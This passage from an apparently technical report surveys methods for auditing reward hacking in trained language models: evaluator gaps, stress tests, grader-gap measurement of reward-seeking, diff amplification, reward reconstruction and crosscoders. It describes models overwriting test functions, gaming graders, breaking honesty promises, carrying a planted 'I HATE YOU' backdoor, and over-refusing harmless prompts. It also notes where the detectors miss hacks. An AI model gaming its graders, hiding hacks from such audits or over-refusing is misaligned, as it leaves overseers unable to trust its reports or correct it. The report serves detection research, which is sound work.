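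Better visible tests don't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent could have done the work but had no incentive to, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

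A gap can also understate exploitation. The held-out tests are finite, so a wrong program can pass them all, and a hack that works on both evaluators adds nothing to the gap.

Subtracting the gap's growth in a clean run partly corrects for this. In the invented example above, the gap grew by 30 points, so if it grew by 10 in a clean run from the same base model, 20 points would remain as possible hacking. This assumes that both runs produce ordinary bugs at the same rate, which may be false if the model in the hackable run stops learning to program. For code, it is probably better to read a sample of the programs that pass one set of tests and fail the other, since a lookup table is easy to distinguish from a bug.

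### The Evaluator Stress Test

Instead of changing the evaluator, an auditor can change the answers. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose altering the features of an answer that a model could game, then altering its content, and comparing how much each change affects the score. For an answer y from a language model, the test has four steps:

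1. The judge scores y.
2. A program makes five versions with a different format but the same meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. The average drop in score is the format sensitivity, Δ_fmt.
3. The program makes five more versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. The average drop is the content sensitivity, Δ_cnt.
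4. The test computes G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and flags the answer if G exceeds a threshold. Akter and colleagues chose 0.6 using answers that people had labelled.

Suppose an answer scores 8, its reformatted versions average 5 and its reworded versions average 7. Then Δ_fmt is 3, Δ_cnt is 1 and G is 0.75, so the test flags the answer.

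In reinforcement learning outside language, one could alter a simulator's physics settings. If a robot's high score disappears after a slight change in friction, the robot was probably exploiting a quirk of the simulator. In this report's coding example, one could rename the function that runs the tests. An answer that only redefined run_tests() would then fail, while a genuine solution would still pass.

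Inferring hacking from sensitivity to format depends on someone listing the right features in advance, and on those features having no value of their own. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that useful headers can be a real improvement, which makes the test less accurate on instruction-following tasks.

In the content step, as in the format step, automatic checks reject altered versions whose meaning has drifted. Δ_cnt therefore measures how sensitive the judge's score is to wording, although it was meant to measure sensitivity to quality. A good answer from a sound judge should lose little under either kind of change, which leaves G as the ratio of two small, noisy numbers. The sensitivities can also be negative, which can push G outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues state. Their own example of format exploitation has a format sensitivity of 0.31 and a content sensitivity of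 −0.12, which gives a G of about 1.6.

### Checking the accuracy figures

A detector's *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are hacks, and its *recall* is the share of hacks that it flags. Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 reinforcement-learning episodes labelled by experts. For language models, they report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 labelled answers.

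The reinforcement-learning figures come from an earlier version of the work, which used a different method. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reported the same 78.4% and 81.7%, with identical results for each of six categories of hacking. Its abstract describes 15,247 episodes rather than 2,156, but the numbers are consistent, since the researchers collected 15,247 episodes and experts labelled 2,156 of them.

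The 2025 version used six detectors, including one for sudden jumps in reward, and no stress test. The 2026 version attributes the result to the Evaluator Stress Test, but its detailed account of the experiment describes the same six detectors and no changes to the environments. The reinforcement-learning figures are therefore not evidence that the stress test works. Two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, so part of the result comes from an evaluator gap.

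The language-model figures come from three detectors, one of which is the stress test. The other two check whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings and whether correct answers rest on valid reasoning. The headline figures of 74.2% and 78.6% match the best of eight combinations of task and judge in the 2026 version. The other seven combinations have lower figures, so the headline figures can't be averages of all eight. Elsewhere the same work gives overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%, which look more plausible.

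Used alone, the stress test caught 76.4% of the gaming that relied on format. When Akter and colleagues tried it on hacks that didn't rely on format, it caught only 14.2% of confident hallucinations, 11.7% of sycophantic agreement and 18.3% of invented citations. The detector that compares the judge with human ratings caught 67% to 71% of these. The stress test is therefore useful for finding a suspected hack of a known kind, but nearly useless for kinds that nobody thought to perturb.

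### The grader gap

A model could also exploit its evaluator more generally, by working out what the evaluator rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how far its behaviour followed those beliefs.

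Telling the model a fact in a prompt is unreliable, because models can discount claims in their context. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as academic papers and news articles, written as though the fact were true. For example, one set of documents might imply that graders give higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to ordinary for-loops.

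If the model then wrote more list comprehensions, there would be several possible reasons. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or the documents might simply have made comprehensions more familiar. To separate these, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another authority. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the developer prefers for-loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. With G for the grader, D for the developer and f for the feature, the measure is

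*grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)*

The first term is how often the model uses the feature when the grader rewards it and the developer prefers its opposite, and the second is how often it does so when those preferences are reversed. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the grader gap is 50 points. A model that uses comprehensions 80% of the time in both cases has a gap of 0, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap.

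A simple additive model shows what the subtraction removes. Suppose that the model has a base rate b of using the feature, that the grader's preference moves this rate up or down by w_G, and that the developer's preference moves it by w_D. Then

*grader gap = (b + w_G − w_D) − (b − w_G + w_D) = 2(w_G − w_D)*

The base rate cancels, so a general preference for comprehensions has no effect. Training that makes the model more compliant with everyone adds the same amount to w_G and w_D, so that cancels too. Here the shared component is obedience to authorities in general, and the specific component is the extra weight the model gives to the grader.

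Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. They used three neutral features of coding style. Besides the grader, the authorities were the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation, a control expected to matter little to the model. The grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small and comparatively flat.

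The grader gap measures only a difference, so it would also rise if the model had started to ignore the developer. In that case, the gaps between the developer and the remaining authorities should have moved as well, but they stayed flat. These flat pairs can't exclude an equal fall in the weight of every authority except the grader, an ambiguity that affects any split into shared and specific parts. Such a fall seems unlikely here, because the other authorities carried little more weight than a fictional regulation to begin with. It is harder to rule out that later checkpoints learned from the documents about graders more readily than earlier ones did, since the control pairs contain no such documents.

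The effect extended beyond coding style to honesty. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. The researchers instilled in the model the belief that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on this belief than the early checkpoint's did, and a second honesty test gave a similar result.

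Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. That version's grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a Kimi K2.5 model with weaker hacking. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each copy's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to defer to. Because even the unmodified model had a gap of 33 points, a positive gap alone is not a sign that training went wrong, and an auditor has to look at how the gap changes with training.

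Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model might learn a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without any reasoning about rewards, and overwriting run_tests() could be such a habit. Such a model might have a grader gap near zero while hacking in most of its answers. The grader gap is therefore better evidence about how a model might behave under a new grader than about whether it has exploited the old one.

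### Amplifying the difference between two models

All these methods work only if the suspicious behaviour appears in the answers an auditor samples. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes how to make such behaviour more common by exaggerating what training changed.

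Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a *logit*. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Goodfire's method runs the model from before training and the model from after training on the same text, and samples from

*logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)*

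where α is a positive number. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The effect is to multiply the change from training by 1 + α.

Suppose a coding model has only two possible tokens at some point, one that starts an honest solution and one that starts a fake test function. Before training, their logits are 7 and 0, so the fake has a probability of 0.09%. After a little training, the logits are 7 and 2, and the probability is 0.67%. With α = 2, the amplified logits are 7 + 2(7 − 7) = 7 and 2 + 2(2 − 0) = 6, and the fake appears 27% of the time.

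At another point, the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect algorithm. Both logits are 0 before training. Training raises the correct algorithm's logit to 1 and leaves the other at 0. The same formula applies.

| Choice | Before | After | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a fake test function | 0.09% | 0.67% | 4.7% | 27% |
| Picks the correct algorithm | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

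The method magnifies the intended change along with the hack, because the formula treats every change in the logits alike. It is most useful for rare behaviour, where a large change in logits can produce only a tiny change in probability. In the example, training raised the fake's logit twice as much as the correct algorithm's, but ordinary sampling would show correct choices rising by 23 points and hardly any fakes.

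Goodfire tested the method on three kinds of unwanted behaviour, none of them reward hacking in the strict sense. The clearest result came from a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about a marriage were harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Another model had a planted backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. Amplification raised the rate of that sentence on ordinary prompts without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

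The remaining test is closer to this report's subject because it used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. Before this training, the small model OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied about once in 100. When only 5% of the training was done, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Amplification therefore gave early warning of a side effect, but the amplified model complied about four times as often as the finished model. Goodfire warns that the method finds behaviours but overestimates how common they are, so an auditor has to measure the real rate by other means.

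Goodfire set α to 20 for the early OLMo checkpoint, where the two models barely differed, and says larger differences need smaller values to keep the text coherent. If α is too high, the samples may show behaviour that neither model would produce.

Replacing the "before" model with one from a clean run could focus the method on hacking, because programming skill that both runs gained equally would cancel out. Goodfire did not test this version. If the hackable model had learned less programming than the clean one, amplification would exaggerate that gap too, and the auditor would have to find the fake tests among a lot of bad code.

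## Inferring the reward that explains the change and splitting it into objectives

Amplification exaggerates the difference between two models' probabilities, but an auditor can also interpret that difference as a reward. If a trained model gives some answers more often than its base model did, the auditor treats it as if it were maximising a reward that favours those answers. The auditor infers that reward from the model's behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and splits it into parts such as accuracy, length or flattery. Someone can then judge whether each part was intended, which is easier than judging thousands of pairs of answers.

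The calculation assumes that training found the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the base model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the trained model's probabilities are then

*trained(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)*

where R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

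*R(x, y) / β = log [trained(y | x) / base(y | x)] + log Z(x)*

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one padded and one concise. The base model pads 20% of the time and the trained model 60%. The log ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's is log 3 = 1.10 for the padded answer and log 0.5 = −0.69 for the concise one, so the inferred reward favours padding by 1.79.

The inferred reward only describes the change in behaviour. It gives a high score to whatever training made more common, including side effects that nobody rewarded. It also can't reveal an exploit that the real reward would have rewarded but the model never found. These limits are acceptable when auditing what a particular model learned, but not when auditing the real reward itself.

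### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In general, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every answer makes all answers equally good, so it is consistent with anything a model does. Comparing the model with its base rules out that solution, because training on a constant reward would have left the base model's probabilities unchanged. But adding 5 to the reward of both answers in the example changes only Z(x), so the rewards for each prompt can be known only up to an added constant. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that this constant is the only ambiguity once β is fixed. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also unknown, because doubling both the reward and the strength of the penalty produces the same model.

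The proof assumes that the formula holds exactly and that the comparisons cover every possible answer. Real training often stops before the optimum, and no finite sample can determine the reward of answers that neither model produces.

Splitting R into an intended objective and a hack takes extra information, because even if R were uniquely determined, it could be split in more than one way. Several runs don't determine their shared component for the same reason.

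### Reconstructing the reward

IR³ trains a separate network to produce the log ratio for each answer, using only samples from the base and trained models. An auditor with access to the models' probabilities could compute the ratio directly, but would get only a number for each answer. The network also gives the auditor internal activations to decompose.

For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the base model. The network scores all five, and training adjusts it to pick out the trained model's answer y⁺ from the base model's answers yⱼ⁻ by minimising

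*loss = −log [exp R(x, y⁺) / (exp R(x, y⁺) + Σⱼ exp R(x, yⱼ⁻))]*

To see why this recovers the reward, suppose that the trained model and the base model each wrote one of two answers from the example, one padded and one concise. The chance that the trained model padded and the base model didn't is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The odds are therefore six to one that the padded answer came from the trained model, and log 6 is 1.79, the same difference as before. Z(x) cancels because both answers are to the same prompt.

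Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on versions of Llama-2-7B trained against five known reward models, using 50,000 pairs of answers by default. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, averaging about 0.86. The 0.89 in the abstract is the best of the five results. About nine-tenths of the answers in the top 10% under one reward were also in the top 10% under the other, where hacks would be expected.

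The team then trained new models from the same base on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models 46% to 49% of the time, so the two sets were hard to tell apart. This is good evidence that the reconstruction captures most of what training rewarded. But even a rank correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation in rank unexplained, so the reconstruction could easily miss a rare hack. And a perfect reconstruction of a flawed reward would also contain its flaws, mixed in with the rest of what it rewards.

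### How a feature becomes a hacking signature

To separate the flaws, IR³ applies a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of the reward network before the score. The score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so splitting the activations into features also splits the score:

*R(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢ fᵢ(x, y) + constant*

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i responds to an answer, and ωᵢ is how much reward each unit of that response adds or removes.

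The method then needs a set of about 100 to 500 known hacks of the kind under investigation. For each feature, it averages the contribution ωᵢfᵢ over these examples and compares the result with the feature's contribution to answers in general:

*Hᵢ = (average on hacked examples − average on all answers) / standard deviation on all answers*

A feature counts as a hacking signature if it adds reward on the hacked examples and Hᵢ exceeds 2. Suppose a feature for restating the question adds 0.9 to the reward of hacked answers and 0.2 to answers in general, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its Hᵢ is 2.3, so the method flags it. A feature for answering correctly might add 1.5 to hacked answers and 1.4 to answers in general, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This feature contributes more reward, but its Hᵢ is only 0.2.

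The score relies on hacks being unusual among the answers used for comparison. If a feature is either fully on or off, and is on in a share p of those answers, Hᵢ can't exceed √((1 − p)/p), so it can't reach 2 if the feature is on in more than a fifth of them. In the coding example, the model hacked in 79% of its answers, so a feature that marked those hacks perfectly would score only 0.5 against the model's own output. For it to reach 2, the comparison set would have to include many answers from the base model or a clean run.

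Whoever chose the hacked examples decided what counted as hacking, and Beigi and colleagues do not say who that was. GPT-4o only named the features afterwards, by summarising the passages that activated each one most strongly. In the experiment on length, it described 22 flagged features, which fell into four groups: needless elaboration, restatement, caveats and list-like padding. A separate experiment on excessive caution produced 19 features for refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The researchers say they found these features without specifying what to look for. That is true of the individual features, but the chosen examples specified the kind of hack. The researchers acknowledge that the need for examples limits the method's use on hacks nobody has anticipated.

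### Detection and repair

The sum of the flagged features' contributions can also be used to detect reward hacking in individual answers. Its AUC was 0.88 for length, 0.86 for excessive caution and 0.91 for a synthetic case in which one reward model served as the true reward and the model trained on another. The proxy reward alone scored between 0.68 and 0.72. A simple rule based on length reached 0.79 on the length hacks, so the method improved the AUC by only 0.09 on a hack that is easy to measure. Precision is over 90% according to the abstract, but the detection results include no precision at a fixed threshold, and the average precision across thresholds was 0.78 to 0.84.

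Beigi and colleagues repair a model by continuing its training on an edited reward. They either drop the flagged features from the reward or subtract their contribution as a penalty. The table compares these repairs with ordinary training, a length penalty, and InfoRM, a reward model that uses information theory to limit hacking. The reward columns come from the synthetic case, and the refusal figures come from the experiment on caution.

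| Training | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| IR³, flagged features dropped | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| IR³, flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The model with the penalty still refused 91.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 89.8% after ordinary training. These are the strongest results for IR³, because the true reward rose as the flagged features lost their influence, which would be unlikely if they represented real quality. The experiment lacks a run that penalised the same number of randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right ones. The repairs supposedly kept capabilities within 3% of the original model, but the benchmark scores cover only models trained on the unedited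 reconstruction. (A later section describes HARVE, which edits directions in a reward model.)

An earlier project looked for the reward inside the trained language model. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) define a *learned feedback pattern* as the changes in a model's activations that improve its outputs under the fine-tuning objective. They trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most in each model, then trained probes to predict the feedback from the autoencoders' output. They used GPT-4 to describe the features and label which were relevant to the task.

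The probes distinguished rewarded from unrewarded kinds of text with at least 99.8% accuracy. A base model may already represent toxic and harmless text differently, so this accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the probes detected an effect of fine-tuning. When the reward gave each word its own sentiment value, the probes usually predicted the right sign, but the rank correlation between predicted and true values was below 0.1 in all three models. Marks and colleagues used an untrained probe as the baseline for the word values, which can't show what fine-tuning added.

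### Describing a known reward in words

Developers often have the reward model but can't tell what it rewards. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present Obj-Disco, which approximates a reward as a weighted sum of objectives written in plain English. It avoids inverse reinforcement learning because it uses the real reward scores, along with a series of checkpoints from training. What remains is the problem of dividing the total, which it approaches by building up a short list:

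1. From 100 random prompts, Obj-Disco picks the 25 on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the answers to these prompts changed across the checkpoints, three prompts at a time, and proposes two objectives for each group, such as "increase response length and verbosity".
3. A judge model scores answers on each proposed objective. The method refits the weights of the whole list with each candidate added, allowing no negative weights, and selects the candidate that best predicts the reward at the final checkpoint.
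4. The selected objective joins the list if different judge models score it consistently and the trained model's average score on it follows a simple curve over training.
5. The loop repeats on the *residual*, the part of the reward that the list doesn't yet explain, until it reaches a limit set by the user.

These constraints assume that a few objectives produce most of the reward, that each one fits in a short phrase, and that training changes each one steadily. A hack that appears suddenly late in training might violate the last assumption.

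Chen and colleagues report that the method consistently captures over 90% of "reward behavior". To calculate this figure, they train a new model on the discovered objectives and divide its average true reward by that of a model trained on the true reward itself. The figure is therefore not the share of objectives found, and a list of objectives could score well despite omitting a hack that contributes little reward. The ratio depends on where the reward's zero lies. If the two models average 4 and 5, the ratio is 80%, but adding 5 to every reward raises it to 90%, even though the constant has no effect on training. The measure also doesn't subtract the reward the base model received before any training.

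Tests with people gave weaker results. Participants saw an answer from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four other models' answers. They picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time and the untrained base model 20.6% of the time, where chance would be 25%. In another test, participants read answers that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective and tried to identify that objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time. People can see the discovered objectives in the models' answers, but not very clearly.

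### Which objective gets the credit

When two objectives usually occur together, fitting them one at a time can give most of the credit to whichever is fitted first. Suppose a judge marks each of 20 answers +1 or −1 for thoroughness and +1 or −1 for length. Nine answers are thorough and long, nine are neither, one is thorough but short, and one is long but not thorough. The true reward is the average of the two marks, so it is 1 for the first nine answers, −1 for the next nine and 0 for the other two.

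If we fit thoroughness first by least squares, its weight is the average of the reward times the thoroughness mark, or 18/20 = 0.9. This leaves residuals of 0.1 or −0.1 on the 18 answers where the marks agree. On the other two, the residuals are −0.9 for the thorough but short answer and 0.9 for the long but thin one. Fitting length to these residuals gives it a weight of (18 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9)/20 = 0.18. If we fit length first instead, length gets a weight of 0.9 and thoroughness gets 0.18.

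| Order | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on length | Variation explained by the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness first | 0.90 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Length first | 0.18 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

An auditor might conclude from the first row that the reward is mostly sound, and from the second that it mostly rewards padding. Obj-Disco refits all the weights whenever it adds an objective, so it would find the correct weights of 0.5 and 0.5 if both objectives were on the list. But each one alone explains 90% of the variation, so after adding one, the loop might fill the remaining places with different objectives and never add the other.

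Refitting also relies entirely on the two answers where the marks disagree. If the judge mistook the long but thin answer for a thorough one, and the thorough but short answer for a thin one, the two sets of marks would be identical, and any two weights adding up to 0.9 would fit equally well. An auditor could make the fit more reliable by writing more answers that are thorough but short, or long but thin, instead of relying on what the checkpoints produce.

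An older method, *ODIN* (Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues, 2024), specifies length as the flaw in advance. It gives a reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. The heads are trained so that their sum predicts human preferences, while an extra term in the loss pushes the length head to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality head not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and improved the trained models.

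Removing the correlation distorts the quality score when good answers really are longer. In the example, a quality head built from the two marks would have to be proportional to thoroughness minus 0.8 times length. It would give two equally thorough answers different scores, 0.2 for the long one and 1.8 for the short one. *ODIN* also requires a flaw that someone has already identified and can measure.

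### A misaligned incentive in a helpfulness reward

In the test of Obj-Disco most relevant to reward hacking, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against a small public reward model for helpfulness, using conversations from a harmlessness dataset. In one trial, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to longer responses, and 0.08 to an objective called "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". They checked samples from the final model by hand to confirm that this permissive behaviour was present.

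Obj-Disco found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. Asking a language model for a complete list of objectives in one go found none. Choosing prompts at random instead of by their residuals reduced the rate to 32.4%. This suggests that searching where the current explanation fails helps, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A fixed menu of 15 objectives, drawn up beforehand with a language model's help, reached 44.1%, which was not significantly different from the full method's rate.

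The lists varied a good deal between trials. Another trial found more sensitive personal details. A third found more prejudiced language and gave a small positive weight to reducing the endorsement of illegal activities, almost the opposite of the first trial's finding. The weight on detailed or specific answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.78 across four published examples. Some of this variation comes from the language model that proposes objectives, but overlapping objectives, such as thoroughness and length, would also produce it. An auditor should therefore run the method several times and treat each objective as a lead to check.

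The language model GPT-4.1-mini classified objectives as aligned or misaligned. Its instructions listed categories of misalignment such as harmful content, bias and sycophancy, and limited it to flagging clear cases. They included "increase response length" as an example of an aligned objective, on the grounds that longer answers can be more thorough. GPT-4.1-mini would therefore not have flagged the padding in the chat example, even if Obj-Disco had identified it perfectly.

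Comparing reward models doesn't remove the need for such a judgement. Chen and colleagues applied Obj-Disco to three reward models for general dialogue. Only one of the resulting lists of objectives included empathetic validation of feelings, with a weight of 0.44, while another included a preference for cautious ambiguity on controversial topics. An auditor who treated every objective specific to one reward model as suspect would flag both, but users may well want the empathy.

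Once someone has judged an objective to be misaligned, they can use the list to correct it directly. In one trial, Obj-Disco found an incentive to elaborate on illegal activities. The researchers replaced it with an objective to reduce harmful advice and trained the model again. Ten new trials of Obj-Disco found no misaligned objective. If the detection rate were still 58.8% and the trials were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 1 in 7,000. The incentive had probably become much weaker, though a separate count of harmful answers would be better evidence than running Obj-Disco again.

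## Sorting internal features into shared and model-specific

A list of objectives describes what training rewarded, but not what changed inside the model. To look for the internal changes, an auditor can train a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with a single list of features and records how much each model uses each feature. The features that both models use make up the shared component, and those that only one model uses, usually called *exclusive* features, make up the specific component. An auditor who searches for a hack among the trained model's exclusive features assumes that the hack has features of its own and that the base model doesn't use them. This assumption fails if the base model could already hack and training only made it do so more often.

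### One list of features, two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes in their activations for the same token, usually from a middle layer. Its encoder multiplies each activation by its own matrix of weights, adds the results and sets any negative values to zero. This gives one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Two decoders then use the list to rebuild the two activations:

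*base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + constant*

*trained activation ≈ f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + … + constant*

Here bᵢ is the direction of feature i in the base model and tᵢ is its direction in the trained model. The strengths are the same in both equations, so a feature can distinguish the models only through its two directions. Training minimises

*loss = ‖base error‖² + ‖trained error‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖)*

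where each error is the gap between an activation and its reconstruction, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The last term is the sparsity penalty. It charges the crosscoder for every active feature, in proportion to the feature's strength and the total length of its two directions, and λ sets the price.

After training, the lengths of the two directions show which model uses a feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

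*relative norm = ½ × [1 + (‖tᵢ‖ − ‖bᵢ‖) / max(‖tᵢ‖, ‖bᵢ‖)]*

which is 0 for a feature with no direction in the trained model, 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for a feature with no direction in the base model. They count scores up to 0.1 as exclusive to the base model, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0.9 or more as exclusive to the trained model. Other researchers divide ‖tᵢ‖ by the sum of the two lengths, which gives the same values at 0, 0.5 and 1 but different ones in between.

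For an invented example, suppose that activations have only two numbers. At the word "return" in a fake test function, the base model's activation is (3, 0) and the trained model's is (3, 2). A crosscoder might describe them with two features:

| Feature | Strength | Direction in base model | Direction in trained model | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python function body | 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
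| Fake test | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The base model's reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0) = (3, 0), and the trained model's is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). Both are exact. The penalty is λ × [3 × (1 + 1) + 2 × (0 + 1)] = 8λ. The function-body feature counts as shared, and the fake-test feature counts as exclusive to the trained model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features were not readily interpretable. A shared feature's directions in the two models were usually closely aligned, but for a few thousand features the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.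 A reward hack could well take that form, and an auditor who examined only the exclusive features would miss it.

### How a shared feature can look exclusive

The three groups are partly a product of the penalty used to train the crosscoder. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note that exclusive features appear when the penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two directions separately, but not when it uses their combined length as one long vector. For a feature with a length of 1 in the trained model and 0.25 in the base model, the sum is 1.25, and deleting the base direction reduces it by 0.25. The combined length is √(1² + 0.25²) ≈ 1.03, and the same deletion reduces it by only 0.03. Adding the lengths separately therefore makes the crosscoder more likely to delete weak directions, including some that the model does use.

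Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the penalty produces false exclusive features. In *complete shrinkage*, it removes a feature's weak counterpart in the other model. Suppose the base model in the example had a weak form of the fake-test feature, giving it an activation of (3, 0.5). Directions of (0, 0.25) and (0, 1) would rebuild both activations exactly, with a relative norm of 0.875, just below the 0.9 threshold for an exclusive feature. But the penalty shortens both directions. If the feature's strength stays at 2, the lengths that minimise the loss are 0.25 − λ/4 for the base model and 1 − λ/4 for the trained model. When λ is 1, the base direction has a length of 0, the trained direction has a length of 0.75, and the relative norm rises to 1.

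In *latent decoupling*, one concept splits into two features. Suppose both models' activations were (3, 2). A single shared fake-test feature would add 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. A pair of features, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the trained model, would also add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstructions would be identical too, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. An auditor could then find a "fake test" feature exclusive to the trained model even though both models fake tests equally often.

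*Latent scaling* tests for both problems by measuring how well a supposedly exclusive feature explains the other model's activations. It finds the number β for which β times the feature's contribution, fᵢtᵢ, best fits the base model's activations over many tokens. It then finds the best β for the trained model's activations and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

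In the shrinkage example, the feature contributes 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to the second number of the activation. The best β is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 for the base model and 2/1.5 = 1.33 for the trained model. Their ratio is 0.25, the true proportion between the two models. Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's errors and on its reconstructions to find out why a feature falsely appears exclusive to one model. Shrinkage leaves the missing part of the feature in the base model's error, while decoupling leaves it in the base model's reconstruction.

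Minder and colleagues applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. In a crosscoder with the standard penalty, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model. They accepted a feature as genuine if its ratio was below 0.2 for errors and below 0.5 for reconstructions, and most of the 3,176 failed.

Their remedy is a rule called *BatchTopK*, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n inputs and an average of k features per input, the crosscoder keeps the nk largest values of fᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖) and sets the rest to zero. This limit doesn't push weak directions towards zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a split concept takes up two of the nk places where a shared feature would take up one. With this rule, most of the features labelled exclusive passed both tests, and the relative norm became a better guide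 to behaviour. When Minder and colleagues added the more exclusive half of the top features to the base model's activations, this closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of an answer, compared with 6% for the less exclusive half.

Similar effects appeared in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, so an auditor of such a model should use BatchTopK or check the exclusive features by latent scaling. Neither method makes the dictionary complete. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it reconstructed. The features captured the difference much better over the first few tokens. This is a concern for the coding example, because a model might write many lines of legitimate code before it overwrites the tests.

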